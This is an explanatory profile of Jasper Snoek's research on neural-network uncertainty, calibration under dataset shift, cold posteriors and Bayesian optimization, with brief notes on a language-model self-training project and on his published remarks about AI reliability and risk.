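By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways to improve models' confidence estimates, but nobody had compared them on a large scale using data that differed from the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Snoek was one of the paper's two corresponding authors and the last of nine listed, a position that often goes to a senior researcher.

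The team compared an ordinary network with several alternatives. Temperature scaling divides a network's output scores by one number, which researchers choose to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. Dropout switches off random units and averages the predictions from many runs. Stochastic variational inference (SVI), an approximate Bayesian method, learns a probability distribution for each weight. The team also tried dropout and SVI on the last layer alone.

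The remaining method was the deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan, the other corresponding author, had proposed with two colleagues in 2017. It averages the predictions of several networks (ten in this study) trained from different random starting points. If one network gives a blurred animal a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, and another gives the reverse, their average is 50% for each.

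The team trained all the networks on normal data, then altered the test data by controlled amounts. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they made 80 altered versions of each test set by applying 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, tested a classifier of newsgroup messages on topics missing from its training, and replaced a growing share of the entries in 37 million online advertising records with random ones.

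To measure calibration, the team sorted predictions into groups by confidence and computed

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If all the blurred photographs in the example fall into one group, the error is |0.60 − 0.85|, or 0.25. The table gives the median over the altered versions of each test set and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

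| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| SVI, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
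| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew, so good calibration in testing is a poor guide to calibration in use. Temperature scaling worked well on normal data but did worse than other methods under strong shift, and on the advertising data it raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113.

Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and their advantage was largest under strong shift. On the advertising data, though, their median calibration error was 0.100, no better than the ordinary network's. Calibration error alone can mislead, because a model that gives each of ten equally common classes a 10% probability every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. The team therefore also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and by that measure the ensemble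 beat the ordinary network on the advertising data.

Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so size alone might explain the result. To check, the team trained networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in a convolutional network) and found no improvement under medium or strong shift. These networks were still smaller than ten networks together, but an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit, which also suggests that size wasn't the main cause.

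The team also tested networks trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, mixing in sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, but even among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were right.

These networks were small by current standards, so the methods may rank differently on today's models, but the problem remains. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Goyal and Ni, of Google DeepMind and Google, write that models combining text and images often fail unpredictably when real inputs differ from curated test data.

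### Cheaper ways to get a warning

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation and storage as one network. Several later papers on Snoek's Google Research profile describe methods meant to reduce these requirements. One describes training several independent subnetworks inside a single network, so that one run gives several predictions. Another describes a way to store ten variants of a network with only 0.4% more memory. A third paper reports a problem with combining ensembles and data augmentation, the use of altered copies of training examples. Each improves calibration by itself, but together they can make a model underconfident.

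Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the networks share. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes, such as cats and dogs. An input unlike anything in the training data can lie very far from that boundary, so every network in an ensemble may classify it with near certainty.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposed making a single network's uncertainty grow with an input's distance from the training data. Snoek was not an author of that paper, but he and nine others wrote the longer version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022).

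Their argument treats prediction as a game against nature. For familiar inputs, the model can rely on what it has learned. For unfamiliar ones, nature could choose any answer, so the safest prediction gives all K possible answers the same probability. The best overall prediction is a mixture:

p(answer) = p(familiar) × p(answer according to the model) + p(unfamiliar) × 1/K

Suppose a weather chatbot recognizes five kinds of request and is 90% confident about one, but there is only a 50% chance that the message concerns the weather. The mixture gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%, where 0.2 is an even split among the five kinds. The worst-case assumption is sometimes too pessimistic, and the 2022 version acknowledges such cases. For example, a network that has learned about trucks but has never seen a pickup truck would do better to answer "truck" than to spread its probability evenly.

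The method, called SNGP, makes two changes to a network. It limits how much the hidden layers can stretch the differences between inputs, which helps keep dissimilar inputs apart. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training examples. The approximation is a Bayesian linear model on top of the network, much like the last layer that Snoek used for tuning in 2015. In a demonstration with two crescents of points, the network needed both changes to avoid being too confident far from the data. In tests on images and chatbot requests, SNGP was competitive with a deep ensemble in calibration and in spotting unfamiliar inputs, and ran about as fast as a single ordinary network.

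Users need more from a model than distance and calibration. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper by 26 researchers including Snoek, defines a reliable model as one that works consistently across real-world settings. It should express its own uncertainty, cope with new conditions and learn from few examples, without special adjustment for each task. The full paper covers 10 types of task and 40 datasets, while the abstract on Google's site lists 11 and 36.

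In one type of task, the model passes its least certain cases to a person and is scored on their combined accuracy. In another, the team compared the model's probabilities with the range of labels people had given the same ambiguous picture. The team extended two large pretrained models, one for images and one for text, with up to a billion adjustable values. The extended models set new records on many of the datasets, often beating models specialized for a single task. This suggests that a general model can be reliable in several ways at once, though the largest models today are far bigger than those tested.

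### Trouble with exact Bayesian averaging

Deep ensembles are a rough method compared with a fully Bayesian network, which averages over all possible settings of its weights in proportion to their probability given the data. In theory this should predict at least as well as a single network. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), including Snoek, found otherwise in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*

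They gave each setting of the weights, θ, a probability proportional to

exp(−U(θ)/T), with U(θ) = −log p(data | θ) − log p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior, which expresses beliefs about the weights before any data come in. A temperature T of 1 gives the correct Bayesian average, and a lower temperature exaggerates the evidence. At T = 0.1, every training example counts as if it had occurred ten times.

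On CIFAR-10, the correct average predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training. Lowering the temperature below 0.1 greatly improved accuracy and calibration, and the averages stayed better than the single network even at 0.0001. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Other researchers had already been using such "cold" versions, in one case because of a programming mistake. The team knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at a temperature of 1.

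The team ran diagnostic checks to see whether poor sampling of the weights explained the result, and found that the sampling was accurate. On artificial data that fitted the prior, T = 1 worked best, which suggested a mismatch between the model's assumptions and real data.

Snoek helped develop one such explanation. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) distinguished uncertainty that more data would reduce to nothing from uncertainty due to noisy labels, as when two people label the same picture differently. CIFAR-10 has little such noise because its pictures are mostly clear and its labels were carefully checked. Common priors assume much more of it, so the correct average for those priors is less confident than it should be. Lowering the temperature partly corrects this.

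The team showed the effect in a simple case by fitting a Gaussian process to 100 artificial points whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. When they set the model's assumed noise to 0.1, T = 1 gave the best predictions. A lower temperature was better when they set it to 1, and a higher one was better when they set it to 0.01. In this setting, changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the prior and the assumed noise, so a cold model is still a valid Bayesian one. Classification has no such exact equivalence, and the team offered label noise as only part of the explanation.

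It also helps explain the success of deep ensembles. Ordinary networks fit clean labels almost perfectly, so the members of an ensemble are confident near the training data and disagree elsewhere. Other researchers have since linked cold posteriors to data augmentation and to underfitting, and *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) returned to the question of the prior.

### Tuning again, and a language model

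Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023. Snoek's papers since then list Google DeepMind as his employer, and his Bluesky profile also names it.

Several of Snoek's recent papers return to Bayesian optimization. A standard program has to estimate the settings of its Gaussian process from a few trials, which it chose using those same estimates. In *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021), which appeared in a journal in 2024, Zi Wang, Snoek and six colleagues learned the settings from earlier tuning problems instead. The program then keeps the settings fixed and uses new results only to update its predictions. The method depends on having earlier problems that resemble the new one.

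Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) revised the Bayesian last layer in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*. The 2015 version trained a network first and fitted the probabilistic layer afterwards, which can make the final model too sure of itself. The new version trains both together. When the output is a number, training maximizes the average over the examples of

log p(y | average prediction) − φᵀSφ / (2σ²)

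minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Here φ is the list of numbers entering the last layer, S describes the uncertainty in that layer's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalizes any uncertainty that remains about the training examples. The calculation needs no random sampling and adds almost nothing to the cost of an ordinary network. The team reported better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than the methods they compared it with. In the 2019 study, by contrast, treating only the last layer had brought little or no improvement under shift.

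In *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training*, Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues (2024), again with Snoek, used the new layer to choose trials. They proved that if the rest of the network stays fixed, training the last layer gives the same answer as an exact Bayesian update. The program can therefore add most results with a quick calculation, and retrains the whole network only when a result is very improbable under its predictions. The method matched well-tuned Gaussian processes on standard problems and clearly beat them on problems where the inputs affect the result in more complex ways. Others are still developing the idea, for example in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026), which cites the 2024 paper.

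Snoek had a much smaller part in work on language models. He was one of 41 co-authors on *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), a project that others led. The team had versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model, write many solutions to math and programming problems. A program kept the solutions it could verify as correct, and the team trained the original model on them. They then repeated the process with the improved model's solutions.

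This raised scores more than training on human solutions did, and larger models gained more. The benefit shrank after a couple of rounds, probably because the model fit a small set of problems too closely (about 7,500 in mathematics and 2,300 in programming). The method also needs a way to check answers automatically, which exists for a sum or a program but not for most writing.

### What he has said about risk

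Snoek's clearest statements about AI's risks are in papers he co-wrote. Ovadia and colleagues wrote that deploying machine learning safely requires models to cope with data that differ from what they were trained on, and that good confidence estimates let a system decline to decide when it is unsure. Liu and colleagues warned in 2022 that a confidently wrong decision could lead to ethical violations, misleading science or even fatal accidents. These passages concern errors in everyday use and reveal little about Snoek's own view of larger risks, such as losing control of very capable systems.

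He has also been concerned about the reliability of research. Shortly after complaining about disappointing papers in the 2017 interview with RE-WORK, he wrote a 2018 paper on empirical rigor with D. Sculley, Alex Wiltschko and Ali Rahimi. The 2019 study was meant to answer calls for more careful testing, and it cites that paper as one of them.

In the same interview, Snoek was optimistic about medicine. He thought progress on fairness, preventing discrimination and differential privacy would help researchers analyse medical records ethically. (Differential privacy mathematically limits what a result can reveal about any one person.) He expected programs to read medical images and heart recordings made at home, but not to replace experts entirely. He said doctors would handle more cases with fewer mistakes and have more time for the hardest ones. Dividing the work this way requires a program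 that can identify the hard cases. Plex tested this five years later by having a model pass its least certain cases to a person.
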